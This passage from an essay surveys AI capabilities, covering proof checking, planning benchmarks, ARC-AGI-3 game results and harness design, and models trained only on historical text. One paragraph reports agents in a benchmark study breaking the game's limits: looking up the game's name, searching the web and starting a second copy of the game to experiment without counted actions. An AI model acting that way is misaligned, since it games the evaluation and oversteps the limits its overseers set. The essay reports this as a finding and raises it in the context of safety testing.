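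A Lean check also applies only to the Lean version of a proof. Torres summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. They found that the Lean proof does not match the accompanying written proof.

Proof checking played a different part in each case. AlphaProof was trained on the results of proof checking, as AlphaZero was trained on the results of games. People checked the unit distance result. For the Riemann hypothesis, Lean made it possible to accept an argument too long for anyone to read, and it probably also caught mistakes along the way, since it rejects a false step at once. Few other fields have a verifier as good as Lean.

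Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams (2026) quotes this remark in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* but adds that the kind of intelligence involved may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so a model that solves the hardest problems in those fields might still struggle to plan a wedding.

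Mathematics suits a general model unusually well. The definitions are exact, the literature contains nearly everything a proof can build on, and what is missing can be worked out by reasoning. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is therefore strong evidence about how far computation can go, but weak evidence about fields that need new information from the world. It is also a warning that progress can come sooner than experts expect. Williams notes that expert forecasters had given only a 10 percent chance that another of the Millennium problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each, would be solved by the end of the year.

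### Where specialised systems hold on

Specialised systems still lead in weather forecasting. DeepMind's GraphCast, introduced in 2023, learned from 39 years of reconstructed weather records. It takes in the state of the atmosphere at about a million points on a grid and predicts the state six hours later, then repeats the step. It outperformed the leading conventional forecast, a physics simulation, on about 90 percent of 1,380 measures. GraphCast is another case of learning outperforming hand-written knowledge, but it is a narrow system. Most of the relevant data consists of measurements that never appear in prose, so a language model trained on every meteorology textbook would still have received little of the data GraphCast learned from.

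Protein folding is a more disputed case. AlphaFold, another DeepMind system, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Ouyang's *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* describes a recent wave of claims that general models are overtaking it. In one benchmark, general models were given the same task as entrants to the early rounds of CASP, a long-running protein structure prediction contest, and they beat the best automated methods of that time. But those methods are far older than AlphaFold, and developers have since trained general models on large amounts of biological data. Ouyang tested whether Anthropic's model Mythos 5.1 could fold proteins as a human expert would, checking its reasoning for signs of memorisation, and concluded that such models recall known proteins rather than work out their shapes by reasoning. If so, they would do worst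 on proteins unlike any in the databases, where predictions are most useful.

A general model may not need to outperform specialised ones. OpenAI trained o1 to write and run code, and a model that can do that can also run a specialised program and read its output. Testing the model without such tools would then understate what it can do.

### Do scores rise together?

Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and they call what the scores have in common the general factor. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, reports the same pattern in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. The scores were positively correlated, and a general factor accounted for much of the variation. Tests of knowledge and of reading and writing also shared a separate factor, so a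 single ability did not explain all the differences between models. The research group Epoch AI relies on the correlation between test scores in its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one number for each model.

The correlation between a model's scores in different fields doesn't show that progress in one field causes progress in the rest. A larger model usually trains on more law and more chemistry, so its scores in both would rise together even if nothing it learned about law helped with chemistry. To establish transfer, someone has to train a model in one field and test it in another.

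Alsagheer, Lu and colleagues (2025) were more sceptical. In *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise*, they gave six models 1,000 questions from the American bar examination and 240 puzzles that psychologists use to expose errors in logic and probability, and reported limited transfer between legal skill and general reasoning. With only six models, however, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a fairly strong relationship. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are also several generations old.

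General models' performance varies most clearly between kinds of task. Leading models were answering expert-level science questions in February 2026, but Bengio and colleagues reported that month that the same models still did poorly at tasks such as counting the objects in a picture, reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in long pieces of work. They also observed that progress increasingly came from techniques applied after the initial training, including refinement for particular tasks. Some of a general model's best scores may therefore come from specialised training, and an even rise across fields could partly reflect developers working on many fields at once.

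### More thinking and missing facts

Letting a model think for longer has brought particularly large gains in mathematics, software and science, according to Bengio and colleagues. It helps much less when the model lacks a fact. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), James Xu Zhao, Bryan Hooi and See-Kiong Ng gave a range of reasoning models factual questions and varied how long each model reasoned. More reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy, and in many cases it led to more false answers.

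Some models made fewer errors after thinking longer, but often because they declined to answer, not because they remembered more. Others attempted questions they had previously left unanswered, and got many of them wrong. In some transcripts, a model guessed and then gathered supporting details until it was confident. Models still did better with some thinking than with none, so the result concerns the value of additional thinking.

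The models mostly lacked information rather than computation. The tests used 2025 models and didn't let them look anything up. A model with a search engine could use extra computation to gather more information, by reading instead of relying on recall.

Some missing knowledge is harder to look up. The physicist Matthew Schwartz worked with Claude on BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations in science. Similar calculations turn up in many fields, and Claude found connections to ecology, population genetics and a dozen others. Schwartz (2026) recounts in *Claude-shaped science* that these connections were often correct but of no great scientific interest until experts steered the work towards questions that mattered in their fields. Claude could easily apply a method in a new field, but it was worse at judging which results would matter there.

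### What reinforcement learning adds

Most of the recent gains in reasoning come from reinforcement learning, and researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or brings out ones it already had. The o1-ioi experiment shows why this is hard to settle. o1-ioi scored 213 points at the IOI with 50 submissions per problem, and 362, enough for gold, when OpenAI let it submit all 10,000 of its programs. It had already written the winning programs but couldn't identify them. o3 beat o1-ioi by 183 points under contest rules, and 149 of those could in principle have come from finding good answers more reliably, without any new ability to write them.

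In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning by the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original (base) models overtook them when both had many attempts.

Suppose, for example, that the base model solves one problem on 2 percent of attempts and a second on 1 percent. Training raises the first figure to 50 percent but narrows the model's range of approaches, so it never solves the second problem.

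| | Average success, 1 attempt | Average success, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.5% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 25% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to anyone who wants a single answer, although there is a problem it can no longer solve.

There have been two main replies to Yue and colleagues' result. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) pointed out that a base model given hundreds of attempts at a problem with a short numerical answer can reach the right number through faulty reasoning. When they counted only answers with correct reasoning, the trained models kept their lead. Mingjie Liu and colleagues, in *ProRL* (2025), trained a model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, and found that it could solve some tasks on which the base model failed every attempt. The original result may therefore apply to short training on a narrow set of problems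 rather than to reinforcement learning in general.

The proofs of 2026 make the strict form of the dispute less important. A base model could in principle produce any text, including a disproof of Erdős's conjecture, but nobody would ever see the disproof if it took 10^30 attempts. Training that reduces the number of attempts to a few hundred has, for practical purposes, created the ability, as the arithmetic of Levin search would suggest.

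The dispute still matters for testing. If reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities a model already has, a dangerous ability may be latent in the model before anyone trains it to reason, and training on harmless problems could bring it out. Testers would then need to allow many attempts, especially in fields such as hacking, where it is easy to check which attempt worked. If longer training instead adds abilities that the base model would not show in any number of attempts, even a thorough test of the base model will miss some of what the finished model can do.

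## How do current systems perform in environments they have never seen?

Language models have been trained on programming and mathematics, so their results there are a poor guide to how they would perform in an unfamiliar field. Researchers have tried to remove this advantage by disguising familiar planning problems and by inventing games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. In March 2026, models could hardly play these games. By September, the best model was finishing almost every level, usually in fewer moves than people needed.

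### Blocks under other names

Blocksworld is one of the oldest planning problems in AI. A hand rearranges stacks of blocks on a table, moving one block at a time, and it can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. Language models are trained on so much text about this problem that they could produce a correct plan from memory. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) therefore introduced Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules but replaces the words, a technique that the planning researcher Drew McDermott had used before. Picking up a block becomes "attacking" it. A block with nothing on top is "province", a block on the table is "planet", an empty hand is "harmony", and a block that sits on another "craves" it.

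In one problem from *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024), a craves b, b craves c, and d stands alone. The goal is that a craves d and c craves a. Six actions are enough:

| Disguised plan | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Feast a from b | Lift a off b |
| Overcome a from d | Stack a on d |
| Feast b from c | Lift b off c |
| Succumb b | Put b on the table |
| Attack c | Pick up c |
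| Overcome c from a | Stack c on a |

A program that plans from the rules finds this solution equally easily with either set of names, because it uses only the facts that each action requires and changes. A system that relies on remembered plans or knowledge of how blocks behave loses that help when the familiar names are replaced.

Early language models rarely solved familiar planning problems that had been disguised. GPT-4 solved 26 of 600 disguised Blocksworld problems, according to a later version of *PlanBench* (2022), a collection of planning tests. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), a model trained to write plans produced no valid ones for the disguised version. It tended to answer with actions from the original Blocksworld, even when the prompt supplied the first step.

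These failures don't prove that the models could only recall, because "attack" and "craves" have misleading everyday meanings that would probably cause a person to make more mistakes too. But GPT-4 did even worse when the names were random strings, solving 12 of 600.

Training models to reason at length greatly improved their performance. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that in September 2024 a model from OpenAI's o1 family solved 247 of the 600 problems, taking about 82 seconds for each. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 in about a quarter of a second each.

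*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compares newer language models with the best classical planners. One of these planners, LAMA, works out its own search guidance from the action descriptions, as FF did in the 2002 competition. GPT-5 solved about as many problems as LAMA. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a later model from Google, beat the classical planners, including the winners of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

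The models consistently did worse with disguised names, so they get some guidance from the meanings of words. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept much of its ability without those meanings, which is good evidence that it can plan from rules alone. But it used vastly more computation than a classical planner, and classical planners are still far better at finding the shortest plan.

All these systems received an exact description of what every action does. Their results therefore show that language models have become good general planners, but not that they could work out the rules themselves.

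### Puzzles with an unstated rule

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025, and progress on it was fast:

- In May 2025 the best models scored 3 percent, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025).
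- The winner of that year's public competition scored 24 percent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).
- By March 2026 the top score was 68.8 percent, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), which puts the average person at 60 percent.
- In December 2026 Yi-Chia Chen won the competition with 91.25 percent on hidden tasks, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

Search can solve some ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with little prior knowledge, but broad training seems to help a great deal. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a program with no neural network that searches for short rules, guided by a few built-in pattern detectors. It solved 13.33 percent of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 tasks, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. On the competition's public leaderboard, a small network trained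 from scratch scored 35.69 percent, while a system built on a large language model scored 87.22 percent, according to *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026).

High scores may also reflect training on similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used the number 3 for green and 6 for magenta while reasoning about a puzzle. That is the standard ARC colour code, but the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark, so Gemini's training data evidently included many such puzzles. A developer can also generate millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train a model on them.

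### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation designed its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, to make such practice less useful. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 original games, of which only 25 are public. The private games are harder and, by design, use different mechanics.

A player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo its last action or click on a cell. It gets no instructions and has to discover what the keys do, what the objects are and what counts as winning. In a public game called cd82, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint, and the player must work out that the goal is to copy the pattern in the top-left corner. Each game starts with an easy level, and later levels combine what the player has learned with new mechanics.

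The games do presuppose some knowledge. Psychologists use the term "core knowledge" for basic ideas that people seem to have from very early in life, and the designers limited themselves to four kinds:

- Objects persist, move as a whole and collide.
- Shapes can be symmetrical, rotated, or inside one another.
- Things fall, bounce and keep moving.
- Some objects have goals of their own.

The games contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go", so a player needs no domain knowledge. It does need suitable prior assumptions, and the designers chose only games that fit the assumptions humans bring.

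The score depends on how many actions a player uses. For each completed level it is

(h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is roughly the median for people who completed the level. The ratio h / a cannot count for more than 1.15. Reasoning and running code are free, and only actions in the game count. An AI that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25 percent for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent.

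Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. Suppose that an AI matches people on level 1, takes twice as many actions on level 2 and just over three times as many on level 3 (a score of 9 percent), then gets stuck. Its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.09) / 15 ≈ 12 percent,

although it finished three of the five levels. A low score can hide a fair amount of success.

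The foundation had ten members of the public try each game and kept it if at least two finished every level, so its claim that people can solve all the games doesn't mean that everyone can. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48 percent.

### From near zero to nearly every level

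When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50 percent. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 records of play to find out why the models of that time did so badly. They usually noticed what a key did but didn't turn this into a rule they could use to plan. Their knowledge of other games was also a handicap, because they relied on superficial resemblances and mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks, and wasted its moves.

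In a third kind of failure, early success hid a mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level of a game in 37 actions on the mistaken premise that clicking teleported its character. The mistake didn't matter on that level, but it did on the second, and the model never recovered.

Scores then rose quickly. The July result for Claude Opus 5 comes from The Decoder, the September data from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December results from Faisal. In the table, the standard harness is the plain interface ARC Prize uses for every model. The right-hand column shows results from harnesses that also preserve the model's private reasoning from one move to the next.

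| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | not reported |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games) |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
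| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

With its reasoning preserved and its effort set to maximum, Astra beat the human baseline on 96 percent of levels and took 51.7 percent fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. It now says that once leading models understand how a game works, they usually play about as efficiently as people or more so.

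However, Astra cost far more than a person. Its best run on the 55 private games set aside for testing commercial models cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. The human testers earned about $13 per game, plus $5 for each one they finished.

The December competition had stricter conditions, since entries had to run offline on limited hardware. Tufa Labs won with 72.56 percent on the competition's hidden games, using a single workstation. Nine months earlier, the best commercial models had scored half a percent.

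In March, the foundation wrote that AI reasoning seemed tied to knowledge, so that models could automate a field only if their training covered it well and the field offered exact feedback. These results are strong evidence against that view. Astra had no knowledge of the private games and still learned them faster than most of the people who finished them. OpenAI could have trained it on many invented games of the same type, as the foundation suspects developers did with the earlier puzzles, and the scores alone can't rule this out. Even so, that training would have given Astra general practice at working out unfamiliar games rather than knowledge of a particular game.

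### Writing down the rules

MuZero learned how its games worked by playing enormous numbers of them. The systems that do well on ARC-AGI-3 learn a game while playing it once, without any change to the network's weights. They write their world model down, either as notes or as a program, and the most thorough of them work roughly like this:

1. Take a few actions and record every frame.
2. Write a program that predicts what each action does.
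3. Replay the recorded actions in the program and compare its frames with the real ones.
4. Wherever they differ, correct the program.
5. Search inside the program for a sequence of actions that reaches the suspected goal.
6. Carry out the plan, and go back to step 4 if the game does something unexpected.

Suppose a program contains the rule that the left key moves a blue block one cell. On replay, it correctly predicts 29 of 30 recorded frames. In the other frame, the block crossed a yellow cell and moved two cells. This error shows that yellow cells matter, and the system can now test one on purpose. Replay only checks the program against what has already happened, so it is a weaker check than the rules of chess or a proof checker, but it catches mistakes like Opus's hypothesis about teleporting.

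The program also makes search fast. With five possible actions, there are 5^10, or about 9.8 million, ways to choose the next ten. If the program tests a million sequences per second, it can try them all in about ten seconds without using any actions in the game. Trying even a thousand of them in the game would ruin the score. Once a system has learned how the game works from a few well-chosen experiments, it can use a general search method to choose its actions.

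Many groups have built harnesses around this idea. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) requires the model to attach a prediction to every batch of actions, which the batch then tests. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1 percent on the public games this way, compared with 13.3 percent in ARC Prize's own test. A harness called PRO-LONG keeps a complete log of the game outside the model's working memory and lets the model search it with code. The developers of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, report that PRO-LONG scores about as well as Schema and WorldModeler, two harnesses specialised for the benchmark, while using 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer tokens (the small units of text that models process). Their own agent wrote 734 scripts over 25 games.

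When ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG, the model built its tools gradually. In a maze game with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, added one for combat and another for moving patrols, and wrote a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened. Without code, it invented a shorthand for its notes. One line, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is a three-step plan for moving the pieces with colour numbers 8 and 10.

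Frieder's agents scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. They test hypotheses with short batches of actions and keep confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files, which remain available when the model's working memory fills up. The agents run on an open-weight language model that Frieder compressed heavily to fit on a single graphics card. He credits the score to many complementary choices in design and training, and found no single component that explains it.

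It is less clear whether the world model has to be a program. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compares the same model's scores on the public games under different instructions. The model could always write and run code, but only some instructions required it to maintain a working simulation of the game.

| Model and reasoning effort | Notes in words | Program | Program, simplified and checked by replay |
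|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 74.8 |

A program alone did not reliably improve results, and with GPT-5.5 it did worse than notes. Replay checking came first in every row, but its lead in the last row is small and could be chance, because each system played each game only once. Using a better model with more time to think improved results much more than any change of instructions. With only notes in words, GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort finished every public level with 41 percent fewer actions than people needed. Sol was released after the public games, so it may have seen them in training.

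Rodionov also had to close some loopholes. In an early version, an agent could discover the game's real name, search the web, or start a second copy of the game to experiment in without using up counted actions. In one case an agent clearly got information it was not supposed to have, and in one case an agent apparently started a second copy. In trying to win, the agents did not always stay within the game. ARC Prize saw no sign that Astra tried to break out of its sandbox.

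### One model, two scores

Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with another, using the same network, and the higher-scoring run cost less. The standard harness shows the model the game and carries forward the notes the model saves, but discards the private reasoning behind each move. The other harness keeps this reasoning and summarises it when it becomes too long.

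OpenAI had found the same problem with Sol in July. ARC Prize's harness threw away the model's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work the game out again at each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew past 175,000 characters. OpenAI fixed both problems with settings it already used in its own products. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

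*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra, with reasoning effort set to "none", scored 96.7 percent in the harness that preserves reasoning, far above its best score in the standard one. Constantin concludes that the surrounding software mattered more than the amount of reasoning.

The headline's claim is true of this comparison but too broad. The better harness gives the model only a memory, with no information about the games or strategy for playing them. Sol had a similar memory and scored 38.3 percent on easier games, so memory alone does not produce a score of 99.9 percent. Astra also beat Sol by 55 points when both used the standard harness. Astra may still have done some thinking with reasoning effort set to "none", because a model without private reasoning can think in its visible replies. This would explain why Astra scored 35.2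 percent with no reasoning effort but only 17.5 percent with low effort in the standard harness, which keeps visible replies for the next turn but not private reasoning.

A harness can also be a hidden source of human knowledge. Before launch, the foundation paid researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the other games. On a version of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent. On another game, the model scored 0 with or without the harness. The researchers had evidently supplied a strategy that suited some games and not others, much as people had once supplied GPS with its table of differences. Such help became less useful as models improved. ARC Prize reported in mid-2026 that Tufa Labs got worse results when it added handmade tools to its lightweight harness.

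According to The Decoder, Chollet accepts settings that any customer can use and that nobody developed for the benchmark, provided that ARC Prize reports them clearly. That rule is reasonable for measuring what a model can do without domain knowledge. In safety testing, however, underestimating a model is the more worrying error. In July, a tester using the standard harness would have concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could barely play these games, while people with better software were getting it to finish most of them. A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities is weak reassurance unless the testers have tried several harnesses, including the kind that the model's users already have.

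### Small worlds

ARC Prize does not regard Astra's result as proof of human-level general intelligence, and notes that the games have a "tightly bounded scope and format". The games are also easy environments to learn in. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so a player can learn from one observation what would take dozens of trials in a noisier field. Everything the player can see fits into 4,096 cells, which it can read without error. A player that loses can restart the level, which uses up a few actions. Each game has a definite goal, although the player has to find it.

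The games also contain little to discover. Successful human players took a median of about eight minutes per game, with no training. Even if a model learns such a game faster than people do, it might not be able to learn a trade that takes people ten years, where much of the difficulty is the number of facts and exceptions.

The number of actions does carry over to slower fields as a rough guide. People need from fewer than five to 578 actions to complete a level of the public games. If each action were a week-long experiment, a level that takes people 50 actions would take about a year. AlphaZero's 44 million games would have taken 800,000 years or more at one game a week, and much of the improvement comes from choosing informative experiments and reasoning carefully about the results. Astra uses half as many actions as people, but at that rate the level would still take six months.

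The games also reward players for finding rules that a human designer wrote, using ideas that every player already has. Scientists sometimes have to invent the ideas they use to find rules. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI systems can invent ideas in this way.

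## Can a model work out knowledge that its training data lacked?

A model can work out new knowledge in mathematics. In May 2026, a model disproved Erdős's conjecture, and no training data had contained a disproof before then. But its training data included most of the mathematics it needed, whereas a planner in an unfamiliar field lacks the premises as well as the conclusions. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests systems without giving them the premises, but only in worlds that people can learn in about eight minutes.

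Some researchers leave a large body of knowledge out of a model's training data and test how much of it the model can work out using general ability. They may train the model only on old books and newspapers, so that it lacks everything discovered since, or on modern text with one subject removed, usually as a safeguard against misuse.

### Einstein's library

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training a system with a knowledge cutoff of 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The proposal appears in IISc's *FIRESIDE CHAT* (2026), a transcript from the Indian Institute of Science. Hassabis meant it as a test of artificial general intelligence, by which he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of humans. He said the AI systems of early 2026 would clearly fail. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind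 CEO* (2026) reports that he made the same proposal at a summit in New Delhi that week and calls it the "Einstein Test".

A model trained on a library from 1911 would have much of what Einstein needed to develop general relativity. He had published special relativity six years earlier, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers had known for half a century that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly in a way Newton's theory could not explain. In 1911 Einstein also predicted that gravity bends starlight, although his figure was about half the correct one. Mercury's orbit helps to choose between Newton's theory and general relativity, so the model would be much better informed than the imagined observer of a falling apple. It would mostly lack computation rather than information. If it derived general relativity, that would be very strong evidence that a model can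 invent a theory, but much weaker evidence about fields where nobody has yet recorded the crucial facts.

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that language models could pass. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he distinguishes three kinds of inference. Induction generalises from many cases, deduction works out what follows from given premises, and abduction proposes a new explanation for something puzzling. Zahavy argues that Einstein had too little data to reach general relativity by induction, and that nobody can deduce a theory's premises because deduction starts from them. He accepts that a language model could plausibly do the deduction if given Einstein's assumptions, but he considers such models "structurally incapable" of the jump to those assumptions.

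That is a strong conclusion to draw from one episode in the history of physics, and later events count somewhat against it. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, regards the disproof of Erdős's conjecture as a real conceptual advance because the model introduced some small new abstractions (Zhang, 2026, *Can AI Achieve an "Einstein-Style" Scientific Breakthrough?*, a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*). The model also relied on ideas already in the mathematical literature, so it made nothing like Einstein's leap. But if a language model can invent small abstractions, inventing larger ones may differ only in degree.

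### Models from 1900, 1913 and 1930

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried a version of the experiment. According to Zhang, he trained a model called Machina Mirabilis only on text from before 1900 and gave it some of the clues that led to quantum mechanics and relativity. These included the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment about a lift whose passenger can't tell gravity from steady acceleration. The model once answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the modern idea of light quanta. It didn't develop the idea, and most of its answers failed and imitated the wording of old physics books.

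Hla's model failed even with much help. Someone who knew the answers had chosen the relevant observations, and the lift nearly supplies the premise that Zahavy considers the hard part. The one good answer is also weak evidence of insight, because a reader who knows modern physics will probably find something that resembles insight if there are enough attempts.

The failures are weak evidence too, because the model was so poor at everything else. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tested it under the name GPT-1900, along with other historical models and two modern ones. The questions came from standard multiple-choice tests on which guessing scores about 25 percent:

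| Model | Training text | Parameters | Easier school science | Harder school science | Choosing a sensible next sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | before 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| talkie | before 1931 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | up to 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
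| Qwen3-4B | up to 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

Hla's model did no better than guessing on the harder science questions. Nobody would expect a person at that level to discover quantum mechanics, whatever clues they had. TypewriterLM, which Luo and colleagues trained, is more than twice as large but scores only slightly above chance on the same questions. Its cutoff is close to the one Hassabis suggested. Part of the gap between these models and modern ones comes from the tests, which use modern language and assume modern knowledge. Even so, these models are far too weak for a failure on Hassabis's test to be informative.

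Talkie, the largest of the three historical models, allows a better comparison with a modern model. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They also trained a "modern twin" on web pages, using the same design and amount of computation. The twin does better on standard tests, but removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halves its lead. The two models are about equal at basic language understanding and arithmetic. Talkie therefore seems to have a similar grasp of language but far less of the knowledge that modern tests measure.

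Levine and colleagues then tested both kinds of model on programming problems in Python, a language that first appeared in 1991. Each prompt included a few working programs as examples. A model had 100 attempts at each problem and was counted as solving it if any attempt was correct. This rule is generous, because a model that succeeds on only 1 percent of its attempts at a problem has a 63 percent chance of solving it.

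Even so, the models trained on old text did much worse than the modern ones. They improved slowly but steadily with size. Every correct answer was either a one-line program, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples. In the most impressive case, talkie was given a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding program by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

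Levine and colleagues suggest that this success involved some understanding of inverse functions. That may be right, but a model that copies an example 100 times with small variations could also swap a plus for a minus by luck. Python is also partly a set of conventions, which someone in 1930 could not have worked out by thinking. The test therefore measures how well a few examples in the prompt can substitute for training, and for a model of talkie's ability they don't substitute very well.

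### What leaks in and what is missing

Keeping later facts out of a historical model is difficult. Levine and colleagues found that talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his legislation. It also had some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later facts can get into the training data because libraries misdate some documents and modern editors add introductions and footnotes to old books. The newest scanning software uses AI and sometimes inserts modern facts while transcribing a page.

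Modern influence can also enter when developers teach a model to hold a conversation. Talkie first learned from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, then practised with a modern model, Claude, judging its replies. After this training, an earlier version spoke in the style of internet lists. Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM, limiting each answer in its conversational training to words from a pre-1914 passage and a short list of common words like "the".

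If talkie derived nuclear fission, the obvious suspicion would be that its training data included text about Hiroshima. Such leaks matter much less when a model fails, because they could only have helped. But the models that have failed so far were small and learned from poor text, which weakens the evidence from their failures. Software that transcribes old pages makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same computation, a model trained on the raw output performed only 30 percent as well as one trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to 70 percent. Talkie and TypewriterLM also learned almost entirely from English, although Einstein and many of the physicists around him published in German.

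Better historical models are possible, but the supply of old text will limit them. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues were training a successor to talkie as capable as GPT-3, a model from 2020, and hoped to release it that summer. *Chronologic* (2026), a September benchmark of how well models represent the past, still used the 13-billion-parameter talkie. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as good as the original ChatGPT from 2022. That would be a large improvement on talkie, but much stronger models could hardly play ARC-AGI-3 when it launched.

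### A disguised discovery

Another option is to use a strong modern model and disguise the problem, so the model can't tell which of the things it has read would help. Pavel Panchekha, a computer scientist at the University of Utah, tried this with Johannes Kepler's discovery that planets move in ellipses. Kepler worked from Tycho Brahe's records of where the planets appeared in the sky. *Can LLMs accelerate science?* describes how Panchekha simulated 30 years of similar records, with about 15,000 observations of a sun, a Mars-like planet and a pole star, as seen from an Earth-like planet. The data were roughly ten times as precise as Tycho's. He removed the labels and told ChatGPT Pro that the numbers came from three probes in a "nanocircuit" experiment and had a very simple, almost geometrical explanation.

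The model tried polar coordinates, triangles and circles. It then plotted the data, broke them down into regular oscillations and found a pattern that repeated every 2.1 units of time, which Panchekha considers close to Kepler's key insight. It kept adding oscillations to improve the fit instead of following this up, much as ancient astronomers added epicycles, small circles that ride on larger ones. Later it found that combining two circular motions explained a good deal. In astronomical terms, this is Copernicus's model, in which the Earth and Mars both circle the sun.

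The model never worked out on its own that the planets' orbits are ellipses. After 67 minutes it described the data as a "breathing-orbit system" and reported little about Mars. When Panchekha told it that the answer was a combination of two ellipses seen through a spherical projection, it thought for another 41 minutes and largely agreed.

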